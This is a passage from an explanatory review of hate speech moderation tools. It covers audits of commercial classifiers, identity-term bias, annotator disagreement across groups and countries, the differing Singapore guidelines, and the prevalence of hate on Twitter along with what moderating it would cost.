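About half the texts in these datasets are hateful. If only 10 of every 1,000 comments on a forum were hateful, then at the Civil Comments rates Perspective would flag about 8 of them correctly and about 33 other comments wrongly. Google's service would flag about 10 correctly and about 578 wrongly.

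The audit also compared eight groups. In ToxiGen, 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts were about Jews. Google's service flagged 385 of these 400 texts, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. A forum that used the service to remove posts automatically would have made it nearly impossible to discuss Jewish life. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen to flag too much rather than too little because it expected human moderators to check the flags, but they object that moderators tend to trust a program's recommendation too much. In its documentation, Google tells customers not to depend on the scores "for reliability or accuracy".

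How the team read the scores may explain part of Google's result. Each service returns scores for several categories, and the team took the highest score among the categories it judged to match the dataset. Google's categories include subjects such as "Religion & belief" and "Politics" alongside "Toxic" and "Derogatory". A harmless text about a synagogue would correctly score high for religion. The team reports that the false positive rate stayed high under several configurations, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a customer who used only the "Derogatory" score might see fewer false positives.

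The audited services, particularly Microsoft's, tended to miss hate speech against Asian and Latin American people. The broad group "Asian" is the audit's closest category for most of the people attacked in Singaporean posts. The audit had no separate categories for Indians, Malays or immigrants.

### Swapping words and hiding words

Error rates for different groups are hard to compare because the texts about one group may simply be harder to judge, a problem Davidson and colleagues had with dialect. Hartmann and colleagues avoided it by changing only one word in each sentence. They used 34 word pairs, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian", "gay" with "straight" and "Asian" with "white", for example. About 25,700 pairs of sentences came from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,200 from HateXplain.

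"Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the five services, and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36. A website that blocks anything scoring above 0.4 would block the first sentence and publish the second. The average gap for the word "gay" was 0.24, by far the largest that the team singles out. Gaps were small for words about women and black people. Words about Asian and Latin American people often scored lower than their counterparts. For example, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, while "Being white is fun" scored 0.33.

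That last result fits the finding that tools tend to miss hate speech against Asians. If a tool was trained on few hostile texts about a group, the group's name may lower the score. But a swap only compares one word with another. "Being white is fun" is also harmless, and 0.33 is a high score for it, so part of the apparent advantage for "Asian" may come from a bias against "white".

The gaps were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a sentence full of insults already scores close to the maximum and the group's name can't raise it much further. The bias therefore mostly affects people who mention a group without hostility. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall. Amazon's had the largest gaps for Muslims and Jews, although it was among the most accurate services.

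In a second experiment, the team looked for the words that had led to each wrong decision. The method, SHAP, hides different combinations of words from the tool and records how the score changes. The two-word text "Muslim neighbours", with invented scores, can serve as an example.

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "Muslim" | 0.70 |
| "neighbours" | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.60 |

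Revealing "Muslim" raises the score by 0.60 if done before revealing "neighbours" and by 0.55 if done after. The average, 0.575, is the word's contribution. By the same calculation "neighbours" contributes −0.075, and the two add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60. An 18-word text, the average length in ToxiGen, has 262,144 combinations of hidden and visible words, so programs estimate the averages from a fraction of them. Even so, the experiment took more than a million queries, so the team applied the method only to wrongly judged texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain.

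The words "gay", "jews", "muslim", "chinese" and "hindu" were among those that contributed most to false positives. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. The words that helped hateful texts get through were often pleasant ones, such as "lucky", "brave" and "health", so a writer who combines a stereotype with praise has a better chance of getting it published.

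This experiment alone doesn't prove that the services depend on identity terms. Most ToxiGen texts are about some group, so group names would appear in many errors whatever the cause, and the team didn't examine the texts that the services had judged correctly. The swaps test this more directly because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that group names themselves still raised the scores of harmless texts seven years after Dixon and colleagues described the problem. The results for Google conflict, however. Its service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" changed its scores little, and the team could not explain why.

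Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. Texts that described hateful events or opinions without endorsing them made up 35% of Google's. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. Among the hateful texts the services missed, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% used an unfamiliar name for the group they attacked.

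These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't measure how often counter-speech is blocked. Counter-speech could be a small share because the datasets contain little of it. The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate speech harmless, and they were unsure about at least as much again. The true miss rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

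### Why one text is often not enough

Most of these tools receive only a single text, not the author's identity or the surrounding conversation. Without that context, they have difficulty classifying implicit hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs correctly.

Implicit hate uses ordinary words, so a tool that has learned to associate insults with hatefulness is likely to give it a low score. In *Not All Asians are the Same*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected tweets from August 2019 to July 2020 that mentioned Asian nationalities, had people label about 10,300 of them, and trained a model to label the rest. The model classed 383,546 tweets as anti-Asian. Perspective gave these an average toxicity score of 0.299, far below the thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 that most of its customers used. Not all of these tweets were hate speech, since the label covered any negative sentiment about Asia or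 Asian people and could include criticism of a government. The model was also wrong about one time in five. Still, the low average is consistent with most hostility being expressed without swearing.

Some text is hostile only because of what it appears with. The hostility of the comment "No, they are not our own" depended on the news from Nepal above it, and that of the caption about "terrorist trainees" depended on the photograph of kindergarten pupils. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences, which come singly or in pairs, can't test this, and that messages that look harmless one at a time can be toxic in sequence.

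Counter-speech often contains the information a tool needs to classify it correctly. For example, "Statements like 'I hate immigrants' are deeply hurtful" can be understood without background knowledge. The tool has to recognise that the writer rejects the quoted words, but it can rarely learn this from training data, because most texts containing such words are attacks.

Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, tested whether better training would help tools tell subtle racism from descriptions of it. They compared 2,000 posts containing subtle racism against black Americans with 1,264 posts in which black users recounted such experiences. The two kinds of post share some language and many themes, such as appearance and crime. Moderation systems tend to remove the posts recounting racism and leave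 up the racist ones, but a language model trained specifically to tell them apart was right 95.4% of the time.

Much of the trouble with this kind of post therefore comes from what developers train their tools to do. A general toxicity score merges two questions, whether a text contains racist content and whether its author is being racist. The 95.4% is probably too optimistic for a live forum. The researchers selected posts that clearly belonged to one kind or the other, and black participants in a workshop helped check the labels. In a real thread, someone may answer an insult by repeating it with a question mark, and only the earlier comment shows what they mean.

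Reclaimed slurs are the hardest of the three. A member of a group and someone who despises that group can post exactly the same words, and no tool can learn to tell identical posts apart from the text alone. It would need to know who is speaking and to whom. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on giving tools this kind of context, including the sender, the receiver and the topic of the forum.

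A forum could easily give a moderation tool the topic and the earlier comments, because it already has them. The sender's ethnicity would be harder to supply. Few people would want a forum to record it, a program that guessed it from someone's writing would make mistakes, and anyone could claim to belong to a group in order to insult it. When a post's meaning depends on the sender's ethnicity, the forum can instead hold it for a moderator who knows the regular members, but this only works if the moderator has time to read such posts.

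## Disagreement over what counts as hateful, from 2022

An audit counts a tool's answer as an error when it differs from the label people gave the text, but people can disagree about the right label. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, disagreed with some of the labels they had used to test the commercial services. Several studies have given the same posts to people of different races, beliefs and nationalities to see how often the groups label them differently.

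Most datasets don't show such differences. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, include no information about who the annotators were. Simple majority voting settles disagreements in 48 datasets. Nine others exclude the posts that annotators disagreed about, so a tool tested on those datasets has an easier task than a forum's moderators.

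### Annotators' beliefs and race

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were hostile to black people without using slurs. In one of these, the writer asked why there is no white history month. The annotators also filled in a questionnaire about their politics and attitudes.

Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denying racial inequality and resenting minorities, rated the anti-black posts much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them more racist (0.53). The annotators' own race mattered far less. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59, a gap equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1, and their ratings of how racist the posts were did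 not differ significantly.

The link between annotators' racist beliefs and their labels is partly circular, because someone who denies that racism is a problem will probably also deny that a particular post is racist. Even so, a company that recruits a racially mixed group of annotators without asking about their beliefs may get much the same labels as before.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two black annotators for each post. The same beliefs predicted the ratings of anti-black posts, but more weakly. Conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, especially when the posts contained a reclaimed slur. Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated the dialect. These results complicate the 2019 suggestion by Sap and others that annotators mislabel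 the dialect because they don't know it, since some may know it and dislike it.

Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those given by everyone else. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect the first group's views more than the second's.

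### Raters from the group under discussion

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested whether members of a group judge comments about that group differently from other people (*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 2022). Of the 25,500 news-site comments they used, a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. The raters came from three American pools: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

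The African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's differed by that much on 12.5%. For threats and profanity, the figure was below 1%. The disagreements went in both directions, as four of the most divisive comments show.

| Comment | Control raters who called it toxic | Group's raters who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|
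| Sarcastic remark that a man is "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (African American) |
| Complaint that a story left out that the killer was black and the victims white | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (African American) |
| Statement of fear for the gay members of the writer's family | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 (LGBTQ) |
| Claim that homosexuality deviates from normal behaviour | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (LGBTQ) |

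The control raters flagged counter-speech and a harmless mention of a group, but let implicit hate through. Auditors find the same mistakes in moderation software, and a classifier trained on these raters' labels would learn to make them too.

But these comments are extreme cases, and the average differences were small. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and not significantly different from the African American pool's. Two pools of five people would also differ by a point on some comments by chance, and Goyal and colleagues didn't measure how often. They stress that 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. But they had picked two-thirds of the sample for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is barely above the sample's average. On the other hand, applicants had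 to answer 75% of the practice questions correctly, which probably screened out some people with the most unusual views.

### The same posts in five countries

A third study, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), did measure the role of chance. For its dataset, CREHate, 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled 1,580 English posts as hate or not. Of these posts, 980 came from an existing, mostly American dataset, and 600 came from Reddit and YouTube discussions in the other four countries, 150 per country. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

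The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. One country's label differed from the other four on another 25.5%, and the labels split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Australian and British labels matched most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singaporean and South African labels least often, on 74.0%. A tool that reproduced the Singaporean labels perfectly would therefore be only 74% accurate when judged against the South African ones.

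Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. When Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 annotators, regardless of nationality, the groups disagreed on about 19% of posts. Disagreement between annotators from Singapore and South Africa was seven percentage points higher. That difference is far too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement is between individuals and would exist within any one country.

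Agreement was lower on locally collected posts (76%) than on those from the American dataset (80%). Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and judged why annotators had disagreed. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics, swearing, and posts that left out information the reader needed.

Some of these disputes come from missing knowledge. Only the South Africans saw no hate in a joke about trees in Harlem, which reads as racist only to people who know that Harlem is a historically black part of New York and recognise the stereotype. An explanation could settle that dispute, but others are harder to settle. One Singaporean post called Malays' "holier than thou" attitude sickening. The Australian and British majorities labelled it hateful, while the Singaporean majority did not. Singaporeans know the context better, but they may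 also be more used to the stereotype.

The ethnicity of the Singaporean annotators also matters. If they reflected a population that is three-quarters Chinese, about nine in ten of the five-person panels had a Chinese majority, and the "Singaporean" view of a post about Malays would mostly be a Chinese one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences between a country's ethnic groups need separate study. Annotators also had to be nationals who lived in the country and had spent most of their lives there. This makes sense for measuring national culture, but it excluded nearly all the people whom xenophobic posts attack.

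### How the rulebook changes the answer

People who read a post the same way can still label it differently if they follow different rules. Two sets of test sentences from Singapore use different rules, though they share an author. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) lists race, religion, descent, sexual orientation, gender, disability and age as protected characteristics, citing Singapore's religious harmony law and its penal code. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called RabakBench, whose guideline takes race, religion, descent and place of birth from the constitution, and age, gender, marital status and disability from guidelines on fair employment. Neither source includes sexuality, so the guideline classes derogatory language about it as "insults".

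One of SGHateCheck's hateful examples is a Singlish sentence cursing all gay people. Under RabakBench's guideline, the same sentence is an insult. A tool that labels it "hateful" is therefore right on SGHateCheck and wrong on RabakBench, even though the sentence's meaning is not in dispute. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a moderation tool for Singapore, uses the same rule as RabakBench. A forum that removes hate speech but allows insults would leave the sentence up if it relied on the tool's "hateful" category.

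Lists of protected characteristics also differ between neighbouring countries. In the Southeast Asian test suite by Ng and colleagues, age is protected in Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam but not in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. The researchers admit that the laws they relied on have not kept up with which groups are vulnerable today.

### Nationality and migrant status

Foreigners are often such a group. RabakBench's guideline protects descent and place of birth but doesn't mention nationality or migrant status. This usually makes little difference, because most foreigners were born abroad. But a naturalised Singaporean may have been born in India, and a foreign couple's child in Singapore.

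Posts about foreigners in general are the larger problem. The guideline's examples of severe hate speech include a call to "kick all Chinese out", but it doesn't specify whether a call to kick all foreigners out is equally severe. One annotator might label such a post hateful because foreigners are people born elsewhere, while another might label it an insult or political opinion because nationality isn't on the list.

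The guideline is clearer about "CECA", a trade agreement whose name became a term of abuse. The guideline's glossary defines the word as a pejorative for people of Indian descent. A commenter who writes about "CECAs" therefore counts as attacking a protected group, even if they insist, as many did in June 2026, that the issue is immigration, not race. If the same commenter writes "foreigners" instead, the post may not count as hateful.

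Other researchers explicitly include foreigners among the targets of hate, as HateCheck does with immigrants. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, lists mainland Chinese nationals, Indian professionals and migrant workers among eleven groups that Singaporean posts may target. Ferrara told the language models labelling the posts that criticism of a policy is not hate, but their estimates of how much hate there was still differed. Platforms have also differed, with TikTok's short definition of hate speech naming immigration status and Meta's omitting it.

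Caution is reasonable because immigration is a legitimate political subject, and a rule that protects migrants too broadly could silence debate about it. But leaving migrants off the list of protected groups also protects posts that call them vermin. Ferrara's approach, which covers attacks on migrants but exempts debate about immigration policy, targets the harm more precisely.

### One post, five labels

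Suppose a news site reports that a bank has appointed a manager with an Indian name, and a reader comments, "Another CECA talent, what a surprise." Five hypothetical annotators label the comment. Two are Indian, one a citizen and the other a migrant.

| Annotator | Label | Votes, simple majority | Votes, Indian annotators count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Singaporean | Hateful | 1 | 2 |
| Indian migrant | Hateful | 1 | 2 |
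| Chinese Singaporean | Harmless | 1 | 1 |
| Malay Singaporean | Harmless | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese Singaporean | Harmless | 1 | 1 |
| **Share for "hateful"** | | **2 of 5 (40%)** | **4 of 7 (57%)** |
| **Result** | | **Harmless** | **Hateful** |

If each Indian annotator has *w* votes, "hateful" gets 2*w* ÷ (2*w* + 3) of the vote, which is more than half when *w* is above 1.5. If the two Indian annotators had disagreed, it would get *w* ÷ (2*w* + 3), which is less than half however large *w* is. Extra weight can therefore change the result only when members of the group largely agree.

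### Giving the targeted group more weight

The argument for giving extra weight to raters from the group a post attacks is that they know how others use its words against them, and they suffer if it stays up. A simple majority isn't neutral either, since it lets the largest ethnic group decide what counts as an attack on the smaller ones. Extra weight doesn't always mean more removals, and it would have kept up the sarcastic remark about terrorism, which all five control raters called toxic and none of the African American raters did. Goyal and colleagues recommend having raters from a group judge the comments that mention it.

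Their own test of the idea gave mixed results. They trained one model on each pool's labels and tested all three on HateCheck. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. The African American pool's model was also worse than the control model at recognising harmless sentences containing "gay" or "queer", which suggests that belonging to one minority doesn't make someone an expert on another.

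A more basic objection is that groups don't have a single opinion. Beliefs predicted ratings far better than race in the study by Sap and colleagues, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that members of a community agree little with each other about posts containing slurs. It can also be unclear whose judgement should count. Indian Singaporeans and recent Indian migrants may see the CECA comment differently, and Kathiravelu found friction between them. A forum could recruit more members of each group, apply the extra weight only when most of them agree, and treat disagreement as a reason to send a post to a moderator, though this would cost more.

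### Predicting each group's judgement

A weighted vote still produces a single label, an approach that *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls "weak perspectivism". The alternative is to keep every annotator's answer and train a model to predict how each group would judge a new post. For the CECA comment, the model might predict that nearly all Indian readers, but few others, would call it hateful. Moderators would then know which readers are likely to find the comment hateful, which they could not learn from either "40%" or "harmless".

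Such a model needs labels from each group, and the groups that xenophobia targets have provided few. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) uses 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled by three Muslims or migrants in Britain and three researchers of Western background. Three people can't represent Britain's migrants. The study has a language model imitate annotators from short descriptions of them. This is cheap, but a model told only that someone is a Muslim immigrant may rely on a stereotype of what such a person thinks. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* also criticizes most of this research for sorting people by one trait at a time, such as race.

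In an early test, naming the country didn't help GPT-4 match Singaporeans' judgments of hate speech. It agreed with the Singaporean labels in CREHate 74.7% of the time when no country was named, and 73.3% when Lee and colleagues asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore. They used a 2023 model and told it nothing about Singapore beyond the name, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer model with more information could do.

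Even with perfect predictions, the forum would still have to decide whether to publish the comment. Defenders of the approach can answer that the decision becomes easier, because a forum could publish what every group accepts, withhold what every group rejects, and have moderators read the rest. Moderators would have to read 44% of CREHate's posts, an impossible workload, but the researchers had picked those posts to include a lot of hate. On an ordinary forum, the groups would agree about most comments.

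### One strict guideline

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls annotation "descriptive" when annotators record their own views and "prescriptive" when they all apply one written rule. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) favours the prescriptive approach for content moderation. Users can read a written rule before they post and cite it when they appeal, which they can't do with the average opinion of five annotators. A written rule also leaves less room for the annotators' politics. Under RabakBench's glossary, all five annotators should label the CECA comment hateful, whatever they privately think of it.

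A definition of hate speech isn't enough to produce agreement, partly because annotators can't use it to determine whether a stranger is being sarcastic. CREHate's annotators all had to read definitions and examples before they started, and their countries still split on 44% of the posts. SGHateCheck's annotators did much better with one definition. The team kept 10,394 of 10,926 sentences because the majority had chosen the intended label, but it had written those sentences to be clear.

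Critics can also say that a strict guideline only moves the disagreement to the people who write it. Whoever left sexuality out of RabakBench's list decided thousands of future labels at once. That is true, but the list is published, so gay Singaporeans can read it and object, whereas people outside a project may never learn who voted if a majority vote produces the same result.

A written rule is therefore the best starting point for a forum that has to publish or withhold each post, provided that the rule names nationality and migrant status and that people from the affected groups help to write it. Separate labels from each group are more useful for checking the rule afterwards. If most Indian annotators call a kind of post hateful and the rule allows it, the people who wrote the rule should have to explain why.

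## How much hostility there is, whom it targets and what spreads

Researchers usually build test collections to contain a lot of hate, so those collections can't show how much of a platform's traffic is hateful. Measuring that requires a random sample, which has to be very large because hateful posts are rare.

### A random day on Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled tweets posted worldwide in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages, including Arabic, English and Indonesian, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label.

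On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% in India, 0.5% in the United States, 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.2% in Kenya. Offensive tweets, which insult or swear without attacking a group, were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

The targets differed too. In the Indian sample, 41% of the hate was religious, mostly hostility to Muslims, and only that sample contained caste-based attacks. The Kenyan sample contained no religious hate. In the German sample, 66% of the hate was political, because the annotators' guidelines counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin".

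How much hate a study finds depends heavily on such rules. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) applied Twitter's own policy, which did not treat political views as a protected characteristic, to 540,000 tweets from the same day. Under that policy, an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful. The table compares the two studies' results for the four countries. Its last column shows how many of the hateful tweets in the second study had disappeared five months later.

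| Country | Hateful, first study | Hateful under Twitter's policy | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% | 32 of 167 |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% | 8 of 52 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% | 4 of 51 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% | 6 of 59 |

In the first study India had about eight times as much hate as Kenya, and in the second less than three times as much. Leaving out political hate can't explain all of India's drop, because religious hate alone made up about 0.7% of Indian tweets in the first study (41% of 1.7%), more than all the Indian hate in the second. A stricter reading of the tweets probably explains the rest, since the second study's lead researcher checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. Both studies found much more hate in India than in the other three countries, but the order of those three is uncertain. The first study's Kenyan sample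 contained only 31 hateful tweets. The country samples also cover only users whose profiles gave a recognisable location, about a quarter of the total.

These percentages are low compared with how often people report seeing hate speech. In a UNESCO survey of 16 countries, nearly two-thirds of internet users said they often encountered it online. According to Tonneau and colleagues, someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they were posted would see about one hateful tweet every two days. But Twitter and other platforms choose which posts to show, and divisive posts tend to do well. Survey respondents may also call a post hateful when a trained annotator would call it only offensive. Nobody has measured how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

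### From 87% to 9%

Tonneau and colleagues used the first sample to test how well moderation tools find hate among ordinary tweets. They scored each tool by average precision, which is higher when the tool ranks hateful tweets closer to the top.

Average precision is calculated by ranking the posts by score, highest first, working out the precision of the list down to each hateful post, and averaging these figures. If a list of ten posts has hateful ones in first, third and sixth place, the precision at those places is 1 of 1, 2 of 3 and 3 of 6, so the average precision is 72%. A perfect tool would put the three hateful posts in the top three places and score 100%.

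Across all the tools tested, average precision was 87.2% on the short sentences of HateCheck and its multilingual version, 40% on existing collections of labelled posts, and 9.4% on random tweets. The steepest fall was in Indonesian, where one open classifier scored 90.2% on labelled collections and 3.5% on random tweets. That classifier may have been trained on some of the posts in those collections.

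Part of the fall comes from the measure, because a tool that ranked posts at random would score about 50% on a test set that is half hateful but only about 0.7% on these tweets. The tools were therefore much better than guesswork, but still far too inaccurate to remove posts without a human check. A forum operator who had seen only the first figure would not have known this.

### Why rare hate produces so many false alarms

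If 700 of 100,000 posts (0.7%) are hateful, a good tool with 90% recall catches 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,300 harmless posts, or 4,965, only 630 of the 5,595 flagged posts are hateful, about one in nine.

The next table applies the same tool to 100,000 posts with different shares of hate.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
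|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1.7%, as in India | 1,530 | 4,915 | 24% |
| 0.7%, the average | 630 | 4,965 | 11% |
| 0.2%, as in Kenya | 180 | 4,990 | 3% |

To reach just 50% precision at the average prevalence with the same recall, the model could wrongly flag at most 630 of the 99,300 harmless posts, or 0.6%, which is about an eighth of the original rate. The same limit applies to any newer model.

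In practice, false positives are concentrated in certain kinds of harmless posts. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best tool scored highest in each sample. Such tweets share swear words with hate speech and are much more common. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some were spelled almost the same as hateful tweets. "Emigration is a catastrophy" complains about people leaving, but changing the first word to "immigration" would make it a complaint about people arriving. Many were replies whose meaning depended on a tweet the tool was not given.

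The hateful tweets that the tools ranked too low were more often about politics or gender, and less often about race or religion, than hateful tweets in general. The tools therefore handled ethnic hostility somewhat better, since researchers have spent years collecting examples of it. Tonneau and colleagues found that tools did better where the groups covered by existing datasets matched the groups people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples). The number of labelled examples had no clear effect.

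That would help to explain why the best tool's average precision was 43% on Indian tweets but only 12% on American ones, although American English has the most data. Political hate is common in American tweets but rare in American datasets, while Indian datasets cover religion and caste. But hate was also more than three times as common in the Indian sample, which alone raises average precision, and there were only twelve samples. I am more confident in the advice that follows from the finding, to check whom people attack on a forum before collecting more examples, than in the size of the correlation.

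### How much people would have to read

If a tool can't be trusted to remove posts, moderators can read whatever it flags. The share of all posts they must read is

recall × prevalence ÷ precision.

Tonneau and colleagues found that, for most of the twelve samples, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.7%, this implies reading about 18 tweets for each hateful one (a precision of 5.6%). Moderators would read 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If they read only 1% of tweets, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

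These figures describe tools that were publicly available in August 2024: open classifiers, Perspective, and two small language models with 8 billion parameters each. Platforms' private tools can also draw on a user's history and the surrounding conversation. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without giving it labelled examples. It caught most of the hate but flagged so many harmless tweets that its precision was very low. Neither study covers the stronger models released since.

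The 2026 study's findings are nevertheless more encouraging about what moderators can do. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifier for each language scored highest. In 100,000 tweets, moderators would find roughly 145 of the 290 hateful ones by reading the 3,200 with the highest scores.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system that ranked tweets by their hate score combined with the likes, replies and shares they had drawn in their first ten minutes. Three moderators read each tweet at the top of the list. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have had almost no moderation. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or some 66 million US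 dollars, at a wage of 20 dollars an hour. For all eight languages, the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of revenue.

The two studies reach different conclusions largely because the first counts hateful tweets and the second counts reactions to them. Under the second measure, moderators can skip tweets that hardly anyone has noticed. That makes sense if the aim is to limit how many people see hate, but it works less well for a threat aimed at one person, who may be the only reader that matters.

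### What Twitter removed

Five months after that day in September, 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages were gone, including some that users had deleted themselves. That is hardly more than expected for other tweets. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate and 8.2% of those who didn't. By contrast, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content were gone. Of the 60 tweets that called for or threatened violence against a group, 48 were still online.

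Scam accounts are often automated, which might make them easier to catch. When Tonneau and colleagues allowed for signs of automation, the gap in removals between scams and hate narrowed by only about a quarter. They conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. The comparison with scams supports this, although scams may also be easier to recognise and less disputed than hate. Elon Musk bought Twitter in the middle of the five months, but the old moderation team stayed for about a month, when most removals would normally happen.

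The removal rates for the four countries ranged from 8% in Nigeria to 19% in India. Each sample had so few hateful tweets that these differences could easily be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that Twitter protected Indians better than Nigerians.

### Singapore in 2025

The Twitter samples don't separate out Singapore. Ferrara examined 31 million posts and comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. About 84% were Facebook comments, mostly on the pages of news outlets and community groups. The analysis did not include HardwareZone. It covered English, Chinese and Malay, but not Tamil, the main language of Singapore's older Indian community.

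A word search found 1.76 million comments that mentioned at least one of eleven groups. A broad filter then selected possibly hateful comments, and Phi-4, an open language model from Microsoft, classified each one. A comment counted as hateful only if the model labelled it hateful under two differently worded prompts. This left 3,323 comments, of which 1,584 were in English, 1,336 in Chinese and 403 in Malay.

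The 3,323 comments counted as hateful make up 0.19% of the 1.76 million, but this share does not measure how common hate is in Singapore. Only comments that named a group were passed to the model, which would have excluded "No, they are not our own", written under news of Singaporeans missing in Nepal. Ferrara treats the total as unreliable and mainly compares kinds of hate.

### Different targets, similar accusations

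The main comparison asks how much hateful comments differ between the three languages. Ferrara measures this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when knowing a comment's language tells you nothing about the thing being measured, to 1, when the two are as closely linked as possible. The formula is

V = √(χ² ÷ (N × (k − 1))),

where N is the number of comments and k is the number of rows or columns in the table of counts, whichever is smaller. The term χ² (chi-squared) adds up how far the counts are from what they would be if language made no difference.

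Cramér's V would be 0.2 if, for example, 60 of 100 hateful comments in English attacked foreigners and 40 attacked a religion, while 40 of 100 in Malay attacked foreigners and 60 attacked a religion. If language made no difference, each of the four counts would be 50. Each is off by 10, so χ² is 4 × (10² ÷ 50), or 8, and V is √(8 ÷ 200), or 0.2.

The three languages differ most in which group people attack, and less in what they accuse it of. Ferrara's χ² for the group attacked was 402, which for 3,323 comments and three languages gives a Cramér's V of √(402 ÷ 6,646), or about 0.25. V was 0.15 for the accusation, 0.08 for the moral language and 0.07 for the emotion.

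Hateful comments in English targeted many groups, most often Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese focused on mainland Chinese and Chinese Singaporeans, and those in Malay focused on religion and LGBTQ people. The table shows some of the themes as a share of the hateful comments in each language.

| Theme | English | Chinese | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to mainland Chinese | 15% | 16% | 4% |
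| Hostility framed by Singapore's official racial categories | 12% | 23% | 12% |
| Conspiracy claims about the trade pact with India | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| Religious tension | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Opposition to immigration | 35% | 30% | 13% |

The Chinese-language hostility to mainland Chinese is another case of xenophobia between people of the same ethnicity.

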